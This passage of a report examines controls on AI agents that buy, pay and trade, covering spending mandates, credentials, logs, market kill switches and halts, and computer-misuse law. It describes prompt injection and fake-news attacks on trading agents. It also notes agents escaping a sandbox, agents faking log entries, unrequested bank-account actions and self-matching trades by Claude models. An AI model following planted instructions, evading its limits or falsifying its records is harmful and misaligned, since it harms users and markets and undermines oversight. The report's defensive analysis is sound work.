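In prompt injection, someone plants text where an agent will read it, and the agent takes the text as an instruction. This can work because a language model receives the user's request, web pages and emails all as text, and has no dependable way to tell instructions from information. A brief from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, cites attacks in which hidden instructions in messages led agents to expose private data from Slack, a workplace chat service, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*.

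A developer could add a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it never to spend more than £80. But the model would then have to weigh that sentence against everything else it reads, including the attacker's text. It is safer for the payment service to enforce the limit. The service could approve a charge of x pounds only if three conditions hold:

$$s + x \le 80,\qquad p \in P,\qquad t < T$$

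Here s is the amount the agent has already spent on the task, p is the shop requesting payment, P is the set of approved shops, t is the current time, and T is when the permission expires. The test does not use anything the agent has read. An attacker's text might still lead the agent to request a £300 payment, but the service would refuse it.

An attacker can still misuse the agent within the limit, for example by making it spend £80 on a useless voucher from an approved shop. The agent must also be unable to change or bypass the limit, and such barriers can fail, as they did when agents escaped their sandbox in July 2026.

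Attackers can also use false information instead of instructions. Ren and colleagues describe AutoRedTrader, a system that wrote fake financial news and refined it based on how a trading agent reacted. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. A filter that looks for commands would probably miss a false headline or a false claim that £80 is the lowest fare to York.

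### The May 2026 guidance

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice on AI agents. In its announcement, CISA (2026) stressed limits on access, layered defences and continuous monitoring. The full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

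Most of their recommendations apply established security principles to agents. Their suggestion that a second agent check each new task against the organisation's policy is less convincing. Ross and colleagues found that capable models tend to act alike, so text that misleads the first agent may also mislead the second, a weakness that a payment service comparing two numbers doesn't have.

The agencies put containing risk ahead of efficiency, and they do not estimate how many tasks agents would fail to complete under these controls. If five controls each independently block 3% of legitimate purchases by mistake, about 14% of those purchases fail (1 − 0.97⁵). Organisations that test only whether their controls stop attacks will miss these failures, and frustrated staff may respond by giving the agent wider access.

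### Buying the ticket, one control at a time

#### Narrow permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. The traveller's agent needs Friday's calendar entries, a fare search and a way to pay. Before each action, the software checks that the agent has permission for it. If the agent has no access to email, injected text can't make it forward the traveller's messages.

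The agencies illustrate the danger of broad permissions with a fictional purchasing agent. To save effort, an organisation gives the agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. These actions trigger no alerts because the agent has permission to take them. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

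Narrow permissions leave an attacker with less to exploit, but they can't prevent misuse of the access that remains. For example, an AI agent that buys tickets has to be able to pay, so it can pay for the wrong ticket.

#### Short-lived credentials

A credential, such as a password or digital token, proves to a website that an agent may use an account. Instead of a traveller's password, an agent could carry a token that works only for that traveller's rail account and expires after 15 minutes. The website checks both conditions at every request, so a thief who finds the token the next day can't use it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face couldn't have used expired credentials either.

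The token does not protect against an attacker who gains control during those 15 minutes. It may also expire before an honest agent has finished buying a ticket on a slow website.

This control is harder to apply to cryptocurrency. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts the limited access keys of ordinary web services with the private keys that control money on a blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions. Whoever holds a private key can spend the money, and nobody can reverse a payment once it is final. Some newer accounts separate permission to spend from ownership of the key, so the owner can set rules for an agent without handing over full control.

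#### A list of reachable sites

An allow list names the sites an agent may contact, such as a rail operator, two ticket retailers and a payment service. The agent's network connection checks every address against the list. This blocks a fake ticket shop and stops the agent from sending private data directly to an attacker's server.

Injected text can still arrive through an approved site if strangers can post reviews or advertisements there. The traveller may also miss a cheaper fare on a site that isn't on the list. Someone has to keep the list up to date, because an outdated one can let an agent reach more than its owner intended.

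#### A spending mandate

A spending mandate records what the user has authorised, and a payment service can check it before releasing money. The mandate should cap total spending, because a limit of £80 per payment would let the agent spend £800 by buying ten tickets separately.

The cap would still let the agent buy a £79 ticket when a £35 one was available, or a non-refundable ticket for Saturday. The mandate could also specify the route and date, but the payment service would then need reliable information from the retailer about the ticket.

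Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that controls like this are what make agents economically useful. On this view, the goal is to expand what people can safely delegate rather than to give agents as much freedom as possible. A traveller who can lose at most £80 has less reason to check each step the agent takes.

#### Human approval

The software can pause before payment and ask the traveller to confirm the train, date, price and refund terms. The traveller could then notice the Saturday ticket, which would pass all the earlier checks if the mandate didn't specify a date. The agencies say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which steps need approval.

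The confirmation should show the booking details directly from the retailer, because an agent that has misread the date may repeat the mistake in its own summary. Approval is of little use if the traveller taps "yes" without reading, and it can't protect private information that the agent has already disclosed while looking for fares.

#### An activity log

A log records which pages the agent read, what requests it sent, and what the traveller approved. It can help the traveller dispute a bad purchase and help the developer find the cause, but it can't prevent the purchase. The agencies recommend that a person review any request to delete logs. They also recommend that agents be unable to write to their own logs, since an agent with that access could add faked entries like those in the Hugging Face case.

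Ren and colleagues rank outside records, such as a broker's, as the strongest kind of evidence and an agent's own explanation as the weakest. In their fictional example, an agent's account shows 3,000 shares while the broker's statement shows 2,800. The card statement and the retailer's confirmation would provide a similar check for the train ticket.

Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of information that a reviewer needs, including timestamped inputs, the model version and any human approvals. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Good records can also be hard to interpret. In a test on failed runs involving several agents, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2%.

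#### Revocation

Revoking the agent's permissions makes its later requests fail. A traveller who notices one strange purchase can therefore prevent the next, but can't recover money or data already lost.

Revoking an agent's permissions works only if every system checks whether they have been revoked. The agencies describe a fictional customer-service agent that relies on permissions approved at start-up, which lets an attacker use them long afterwards. If an agent has created sub-agents, the revocation has to reach those too. The ACM brief found that users typically can't discover what permissions their agents hold, or revoke them.

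### Tying an action to a person

To hold someone responsible for an agent's purchase, an investigator has to know which agent made it. The agencies recommend that every agent have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted registry. The agent signs each request with its private key, and the recipient can use the matching public key to confirm that the request came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it.

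If the traveller disputes the £80 payment, an investigator could trace it in four steps:

1. The signature identifies the key behind the payment.
2. The registry identifies the agent that holds the key and the company that deployed it.
3. The company's records identify the traveller who set the task.
4. The mandate shows what the traveller authorised.

If several agents share a key, the logs can't show which of them acted. If someone steals a key, the logs look legitimate but identify the wrong agent. If the traveller gives the agent a password instead, the website may record only a customer logging in.

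Even a complete trail does not settle who should pay for a mistake. Gong points out that an agent acts for a person or institution but may depend on a model, a data provider and other agents, each run by a different company. According to the ACM brief, no case law determines whether the model's provider, the deploying company or the user is responsible when an agent causes harm.

### What payment schemes prove

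Several groups are developing standard ways for agents to identify themselves and pay. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main schemes work and how widely people used them in early 2026.

| Scheme | What it can prove | What it leaves unproved | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Which agent is acting, and that it is within its spending limit | Whether injected text is steering the agent | Draft standard with limited use |
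| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | What payment the agents agreed on | Whether the user would have agreed | Research proposal |
| x402 | That the agent paid the price a website asked | Whether a person approved the purchase | Early use by Coinbase and others |
| Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) | That the agent paid, with a receipt | Whether the purchase suited the user's task | Live, and the most mature |
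| Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP) | That two agents signed terms and an evaluator accepted the result | Whether the evaluator judged correctly | In use on one platform |

The x402 scheme takes its name from a web code that means "payment required". When an agent requests a paid service, the website replies with this code and payment instructions. The agent then pays and repeats the request. This suits software that makes many small purchases of data, but it doesn't require a person to authorise anything.

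MPP, which the payments companies Stripe and Tempo co-wrote, uses a similar exchange and adds a receipt. It also offers pay-as-you-go sessions, in which the agent sets money aside in advance and draws on it while using a service.

ACP holds the buyer's money until another agent, the evaluator, judges whether the buyer received what it paid for. This protects the buyer from a dishonest seller, but an attacker who controls the evaluator could release money for worthless work.

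The schemes closest to everyday use are better at proving that a payment was made than that the user consented to it. ERC-8004 includes spending limits and revocation, which would help the traveller most, but it is still a draft. Mao and colleagues also report that agents on one platform had paid each other over $3 million without any such holding arrangement or verification. That figure is unaudited and comes from the people proposing a standard to fix the problem.

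These schemes mainly serve blockchains and online software services. A traveller who pays by card still depends on the bank's and the ticket retailer's controls.

### How much a person can approve

Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a person to check all of an agent's actions is "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026). At the rate Robinhood's customers use agents, checking each tool use for 30 seconds would take 100 minutes per account per day. People who face that many approval requests are also likely to stop reading them.

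Human approval is most justified for actions that nobody can undo, such as making a blockchain payment or deleting a database. The agencies recommend it for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised individuals to have a person review and approve what their agents do.

Many customers may also prefer limits on what agents can do. KPMG's *Bringing customers with you* cites a survey of 5,026 UK adults for the Mills Review, in which 55% saw at least one benefit in using AI for financial services, but only 20% would use AI that acts autonomously.

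Breeden objects to checking every action, which is compatible with requiring approval for the most serious ones. But it is hard to decide which actions are serious enough. An attacker could split a large theft into payments too small to need approval, although a cap on total spending would limit the loss. Information is harder to protect with approvals and caps. Filling in a web form looks routine, but if the agent enters something private, nobody can take it back. Restricting what the agent can read is a better defence here, because it keeps private information out of the agent's reach.

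The amount of approval an agent needs can also change as it builds a record. The agencies recommend starting with close supervision and little access, then gradually loosening supervision and widening access if the agent performs well. Mao and colleagues distinguish between supervised agents, whose users approve exceptions to strict limits, and delegated agents, whose users only review them periodically. The traveller might confirm the first few tickets, then let the agent buy cheap, refundable ones without confirmation.

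### Why banks are blocking agents

In October 2026, several large US banks restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi does not let these agents log in or make transactions, though customers can still give certain data services read-only access. Bank of America is limiting access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It also wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents too.

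Some of Canada's largest banks have also barred outside agents from online banking, according to The Canadian Press' *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026).

Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026) quotes an Axios report that major US banks were finding unauthorised agents inside customer accounts. Some of these agents attempted actions that their users did not seem to have requested. Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) reports that customers had given agents their passwords. A password typically lets an agent do almost anything the customer can do online, and it keeps working until someone changes it. Bank of America is trying to prevent cases in which customers can't trace money that an agent has moved.

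But blocking agents also protects the banks' profits. Agents could move idle cash into accounts that pay more interest, as Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) noted. A customer who moved $10,000 from an account that pays nothing to one that pays 4% would earn $400 a year, and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds. Albu reports that US lenders have raised this prospect with regulators.

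According to Reuters, British banks were by then racing to adopt agents themselves. Their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, promised to protect retail customers' interests. A bank that supplies the agent knows which agent is acting and can restrict it directly, but it has little reason to build one that moves customers' savings to a rival. KPMG, which advises banks, warns them that customers may come to trust someone else's AI instead.

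Citi's read-only access is a sensible limit for an agent that only gives advice. A ban on all transactions is harder to justify if a bank could issue revocable tokens for small payments or for transfers between a customer's own accounts. Robinhood's dedicated accounts show that a financial company can offer limited access, although its customers bear the losses. A ban may also lead more people to share their passwords, which would make agents harder to identify.

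Computer-misuse law may affect whether a bank can refuse an agent that its customer has authorised. Bank of America says it will keep its restriction while it develops liability rules. If banks still refuse even limited access once such rules exist, it will be more convincing that their reasons are commercial.

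## Order checks, trading halts and loss limits

A spending limit protects the customer's money but does little for other investors. An agent spends nothing when it sells shares its customer already owns, yet the price can collapse if hundreds of agents sell the same shares at once. Brokers and exchanges therefore apply further controls to orders. They built most of these for conventional trading programs, years before anyone connected a language model to a brokerage account.

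### From the agent to the exchange

An agent sends its order to a broker, which passes it to an exchange, often through a larger trading firm. Suppose the saver's agent has to buy $1,000 of company B at $50 a share. It should order 20 shares but confuses dollars with shares and orders 1,000, worth $50,000. The broker's pre-trade check rejects the order because the account holds only $10,000 in total.

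Suppose the agent correctly orders 20 shares but misreads the broker's reply and resends the order every few seconds. Each order is small enough to pass a size check, so the broker can catch the mistake only by looking for duplicates or adding up the account's recent purchases. If it does neither, surveillance software may flag the pattern afterward. Staff can then use a kill switch, which cancels the agent's waiting orders and blocks new ones. If the buying moves the price far enough, the exchange's circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone.

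| Control | Who operates it | When it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | Broker or trading firm | Before an order reaches the exchange | Harmful patterns made up of ordinary orders |
| Surveillance | Broker, trading firm and exchange | During or after trading | Nothing in principle, but the trades have already happened |
| Kill switch | Broker or trading firm | When staff or an automatic rule triggers it | Shares the agent has already bought or sold |
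| Circuit breaker | Exchange | After a large price move | Harm that moves the price slowly or only a little |

US exchanges use a circuit breaker called Limit Up-Limit Down, which keeps trades in individual stocks within a band around the stock's average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole US stock market when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day.

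### What US and EU rules require

Until 2010, some US brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. By one estimate, this "naked access" accounted for 38% of daily trading in US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, banned it that November by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second for two minutes before anyone notices. If each order is for 300 shares at $20, the total is:

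$$1{,}000 \times 120 \times 300 \times \$20 = \$720\ \text{million}$$

A broker that connects customers to an exchange must now:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones
- block trades that a customer is not allowed to make, and keep unauthorised people off its trading systems
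- send its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades

With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. One commenter objected that the delay from the checks would ruin the strategies of some small trading firms. The SEC accepted that the rule could hurt them but considered the risk to the whole market more important. A language model takes seconds or minutes to decide on a trade, so its user loses almost nothing by waiting a fraction of a second for a check.

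The market access rule applies whether a person or a program chose the trade, and regardless of anyone's intent, so it is easier to apply to AI agents than the US laws on manipulation. Robinhood can make its customers bear their agents' losses, but whichever broker connects the agents' orders to the exchange still has to check them.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets more detailed requirements for investment firms that trade with algorithms. Firms must limit the price, value and size of each order, as well as the number of messages they send to an exchange. After a preset number of repeated trades, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Software must alert staff to unexpected trading within five seconds. Alerts about possible manipulation can wait until the start of the next trading day, so they can come too late to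 stop a crash.

Firms also need "kill functionality", the regulation's term for the ability to cancel any or all of their waiting orders immediately. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to trigger the cancellation, though a firm doesn't need one button for all its systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to have policies for managing volatility, suspending access and making members operate their own kill switches.

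#### Warnings that a trader can override

In February, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national regulators, partly because those regulators had supervised pre-trade checks differently. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, the briefing draws on lessons from a 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets and gives guidance on hard and soft blocks. A hard block stops an order, while a soft block shows a warning that the trader can override.

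The 2022 crash shows why it matters whether a check blocks an order or only warns about it. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked part of the order and displayed a warning about the rest. The trader dismissed the warning, and about $1.4 billion of shares sold before the trader cancelled the order.

An agent could make the same mistake. If a broker's software returns a warning but still accepts the order, the protection depends on how the model interprets the warning. EU rules let firms override their own blocks only temporarily and in exceptional cases, with a check by risk staff and approval from a designated person. That approval would not guard against an agent's mistakes if the firm let the agent give it.

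The EU rules on algorithmic trading do not mention AI. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* notes that regulators still expect firms to cover AI's influence in their annual self-assessments, although ESMA's briefing is not binding. Firms must also be able to suspend a bought-in algorithm without the supplier's consent, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. US futures regulators are at an earlier stage and scheduled a panel for 28 October on whether and how their rules should apply to trades by autonomous agents, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

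### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The market access rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when a conventional program nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a New Jersey trading firm. Seven years earlier, Knight had moved some code in its order-sending software. The move broke an old function that nobody was supposed to use any more, but Knight left it in place. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and some customer orders began to trigger the broken function.

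Knight Capital's software could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes. Knight traded 397 million shares and was left with several billion dollars of unwanted positions. It eventually lost more than $460 million. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

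In its first case under the market access rule, the SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked several safeguards. Knight did not compare the orders leaving its software with the orders coming in, a check that would have shown millions of orders going out for 212 received. The account that received the unwanted shares was not linked to the automatic controls on the firm's total exposure. Employees also lacked adequate written procedures for responding to a serious malfunction. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

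A kill switch could have limited the damage, but only if someone had used it quickly, and Knight would still have held the shares it had already bought. An automatic limit on total exposure suits this kind of failure better because it doesn't depend on anyone reading an email.

A rule does not ensure that firms comply. Knight's $12 million fine was less than 3% of its loss, so the loss gave other firms a much stronger reason than the fine to improve their controls. Even so, FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists missing order limits and capital thresholds among its examiners' findings in its *Market Access Rule* guidance.

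### What order checks did to Claude's trading

Unlike Knight's broken software, an agent can place improper orders while working normally. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose et al., 2026) tested whether pre-trade checks prevent this and how much ordinary trading they block. The study ran 1,680 sessions in a simulated market, 1,440 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the more capable Sonnet 5.5. In each 12-minute session, the model made a decision every minute.

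In some sessions, the model had to buy a set number of shares cheaply. In others, it acted as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time while keeping its holdings small. The researchers varied the checks and sometimes added a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. Surveillance software then searched the orders for four suspicious patterns, three of which resembled spoofing.

The buying task set off no alerts. In the market-making task, every alert was a self-match, in which the model's new order traded with one of its own older orders. Self-matches create trading volume without any change of ownership, which can mislead other investors. Doing this deliberately is a form of manipulation called wash trading. These models had a legitimate task, and nobody asked them to trade with themselves.

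The table shows the market-making results. Two-sided trading is the smaller of the amounts bought and sold, in the simulation's units.

| Model | Instructions | Sessions with alerts, no checks | Two-sided trading, no checks | Two-sided trading, strictest checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | Task only | 10 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Task and reminder | 2 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Task only | 2 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
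| Haiku 5.5 | Task and reminder | 1 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

With the checks on, there were inevitably no alerts, because the checks rejected any order that would have traded with another of the model's own. The absence of alerts therefore showed that the checks worked, but not that the models had learned to avoid self-matches or that the surveillance software was accurate. A broker that reports no alerts from its agents should also report how many orders it rejected.

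The strictest checks reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%. Only 16 of its 89 rejected orders were self-matches, while 63 broke a limit on how many different prices it could quote at once. That limit guards against a form of spoofing that neither model attempted, so a check for self-matches alone would probably have removed the same alerts while reducing two-sided trading less. But dropping the other limits would be risky, because a different agent might do what they are meant to prevent.

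The reminder made Sonnet's alerts rarer without clearly reducing its trading. Haiku set off hardly any alerts even without the reminder, which reduced its two-sided trading by about a fifth. Two in 30 Sonnet sessions still set off alerts with the reminder, so it can't replace a check.

Surveillance also has limits. A detector that Nandi and colleagues trained on order records wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large market maker that followed legitimate rules. Automated searches found trading patterns that set off none of the study's original alerts, although Sonnet refused every request to look for them.

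The study covers two models from one company, each trading a single asset, and 7% to 8% of the sessions were incomplete. Its alerts are not legal findings. Its method is the most useful part, since a broker could run the same comparison before changing an agent's model, instructions or limits.

### Trading agents designed without a stop

TradeGauntlet tested one agent at a time, but the danger grows when many agents react together. Wang and Saxena examined this danger with FARSIGHT, a framework for rating how well trading agents withstand market shocks and attacks. They rated 15 designs from published academic papers and audited the code of the seven with public code.

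None of the papers describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model, or an agent that both records where its news comes from and confirms it with a second source. In the released code, nothing outside the model enforces a limit on losses or holdings. QuantAgent describes one of the stronger designs, with a risk-monitoring agent and a loss limit, but its code contains neither.

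Waiting for the model can take minutes. TradingAgents, the most widely used of these designs, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. Knight's software sent over 350,000 orders in the same length of time.

The ratings may miss controls that a running system has but its paper doesn't mention. The seven code releases are research prototypes that produce decisions but can't place orders, so anyone connecting one to a broker would have to add order placement and could add limits too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did most of the code audit after receiving the researchers' ratings of the papers, which may have influenced its own ratings.

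#### How the models responded to a headline

To estimate what the lack of these controls could cost, Wang and Saxena first tested how three language models trade. Each model held 300 shares and saw recent prices, sometimes with an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw the headline, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they almost always sold all 300 shares.

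Without the headline, the models differed. Luna did not trade. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its holding was already losing money, while Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold.

The researchers also replayed four real hoaxes. All three models sold every time they read a version of the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 2000. Luna usually held its shares after reading the false 2013 report about the White House, and wrote that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the report named President Obama and in 96% when it referred only to "the President". Gemini often recognised the original wording as a famous hoax, so replaying old hoaxes word for word can make a model look more sceptical than it is.

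#### What happened in the simulated market

The researchers then let hundreds of agents trade according to these responses in a simulated market for one asset, worth $100. Each second, the price changes as follows:

$$\Delta p = \lambda \times (\text{shares bought} - \text{shares sold}) + \text{noise}$$

The factor λ sets how far each share moves the price, and it rises when the market is volatile. Value traders, who know what the asset is worth, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. Under steady selling, the price settles where their purchases match the sales, so the speed of selling matters as well as the amount. If someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price should settle about 200 ÷ 80 = $2.50 below $100. In the simulation it fell 2.6%. Selling 220,000 shares over five minutes, about 733 a second, caused a fall of 9.2%, similar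 to the Flash Crash of 2010.

Four hundred agents with 300 shares each also hold 120,000 shares. After a fake headline, they sold at nearly the same time, within about four minutes. The price fell by almost 10% on average, and by at least 5%, the threshold for a crash, in every run. Without agents, the headline lowered the price by only 0.1%.

The agents could also worsen a fall that someone else had started. A group of 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the 9.2% crash to 17.3% by selling as the price dropped. This result depends heavily on the model. Gemini agents deepened the crash to only 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect.

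#### Which stops worked

The researchers tested several controls. An automatic halt froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after the price fell unusually sharply within one minute. Hard loss limits capped each agent's holding and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. Both controls used the broker's data and required no decision from the model. The table shows the average maximum price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

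| Controls | After the fake headline | During the ten-minute sale | During the 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second news source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard loss limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
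| Halt and loss limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause, modelled on Limit Up-Limit Down, did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. The agents' orders arrived over several minutes, so the average price fell along with the current price. If the average has already dropped to $96, for example, the lower edge of a 5% band is $91.20, and a price of $92 does not trigger a pause. The pause did start during the 2010-sized crash and removed about half of the extra fall.

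The trading halt alone provided most of the protection. The loss limits were less effective against the headline because the agents sold before they had lost anything. Requiring a second source prevented the crash triggered by the headline but had no effect on agents reacting to prices.

The type of loss limit also matters. A stop-loss, a common kind of limit, sells a holding once its price falls to a set level. When the researchers used stop-losses instead of the hard limits, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed the price down to other agents' limits, which set off more sales. A limit that only stops an agent from trading does not cause this chain reaction, but the agent's owner still holds the falling shares.

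A broker's pre-trade checks would probably not have stopped these crashes. A customer who sells 300 shares they own isn't borrowing money, duplicating an order or trading an unusual amount. The market access rule sets limits for each customer and each broker, but here the harm comes from many acceptable orders at once. A broker with thousands of agents on its platform could look for this pattern across accounts. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank is exploring stops that would cover the wider market.

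### Would the same happen in a real market?

The simulated agents have more in common than real ones are likely to have. They all hold the same asset and take equally long to decide, and nearly all receive the headline at the same moment. When decision times varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 still crashed it in 97%. Mixing the three models made little difference to the crash triggered by the headline, because all three sold on the news.

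Wang and Saxena's simulated agents also have far more money than Robinhood's. Each holds $30,000 of the asset, while Robinhood's agent accounts hold about $1,700 on average. Wang and Saxena found that a market five times as deep crashed with 1,500 agents, and point out that this is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But those 1,500 agents would have $45 million in one company, or 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts. For now, such a crash is plausible only in thinly traded shares that are unusually popular with agents' owners. It becomes more plausible as people give agents more money.

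The researchers also did not test commercial products. They argue that these products probably share the same weaknesses because their structure is similar. However, commercial brokers must follow the market access rule, and some may run halts or loss limits that they don't publish. There is some evidence of gaps elsewhere in finance. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting model failures.

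#### False alarms and trapped sellers

Automatic halts sometimes stop trading when nothing is wrong. In an hour without any shock, the halt froze DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times, because their own trades moved the price. With a higher threshold, these figures fell to 0.2 and 1.5, and the halt still prevented most of the extra fall in a crash.

A more serious objection is that a halt can trap people who have good reason to sell. The researchers tested this with true bad news that cut the asset's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below its new value and left their owners 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had kept the asset. With the halt and loss limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. On average, the halt protected the agents' owners from selling too cheaply.

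This result depends on value traders who know the right price and keep buying. In a real crash, nobody can be sure what a share is worth, and buyers may disappear. The price could then keep falling during the halt, which would be worst for an owner who had borrowed to invest or needed cash that day. A halt that applies only to agents also lets everyone else sell first. A broker could let customers sell by hand while their agents are frozen, but if most did, the crash would resume.

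#### Selling before the halt

Traders who expect a halt may also hurry to sell before it begins, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the circuit breaker. Many observers blamed the magnet effect for the closures, although there were other reasons for share prices to fall that week.

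FARSIGHT can't show whether agents would sell early in anticipation of a halt, because its simulated agents sold with fixed probabilities that depended only on the news, the recent price change and their own losses. A real language model might read about its broker's threshold and sell early, and an agent trained on trading profits could learn to do so by trial and error. Researchers could test this by telling the models about the halt and letting them make each decision as the price falls.

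## What computer-misuse law covers and where it falls short

To convict someone under computer-misuse law, a prosecutor usually has to prove what that person intended or knew. A pre-trade check, by comparison, rejects an oversized order regardless of what the sender meant to do. The law therefore works well against someone who orders an agent to break into a computer, provided the police can find that person, but it works badly when an agent breaks in during a task that nobody meant to be harmful.

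### The main offences

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) protects nearly every computer connected to the internet, including those abroad whose use affects US commerce. The table lists the offences most relevant to AI agents, numbered as in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*.

| CFAA offence | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information | Intends the access |
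| (a)(4) | Gaining such access to further a fraud, and obtaining something of value | Knows of the access and intends to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that damages a computer | Knows of the sending and intends the damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and damaging it | Intends the access and is reckless about the damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intends the access |

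Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Someone who copies a file without changing it has probably caused no damage, but has still obtained information under (a)(2). Loss is broader and includes the victim's reasonable costs of responding to the intrusion. A first offence under (a)(2) carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if, for example, the offender acted for commercial advantage.

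The main British offences are in the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*.

| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making a computer perform any function in order to gain access to a program or data | Intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised | 2 years |
| 3 | Doing an unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knows that the act is unauthorised, and intends to impair a computer or its data or is reckless about doing so | 10 years |
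| 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining an article, such as a program, for use in one of the Act's other offences | Intends the article for such use or, when supplying it, believes such use is likely | 2 years |

A person can commit the section 1 offence without gaining access, since a single attempt to guess a password makes a computer perform a function. Under section 3, doing an act includes causing someone or something else to do it, so using an agent is no defence.

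In both the United States and Britain, prosecutors can prove recklessness instead of an intention to cause damage. But American prosecutors must still prove that the defendant intended the access, and British prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knew the act was unauthorised. Most of the dispute over the 2026 intrusions concerns these requirements.

### A person orders a break-in

Suppose a fraudster tells an agent to get into a shop's customer database and copy the card numbers. The fraudster intentionally accesses the shop's computers through the agent, much as a burglar can open a safe with a drill. The instruction is good evidence of intent.

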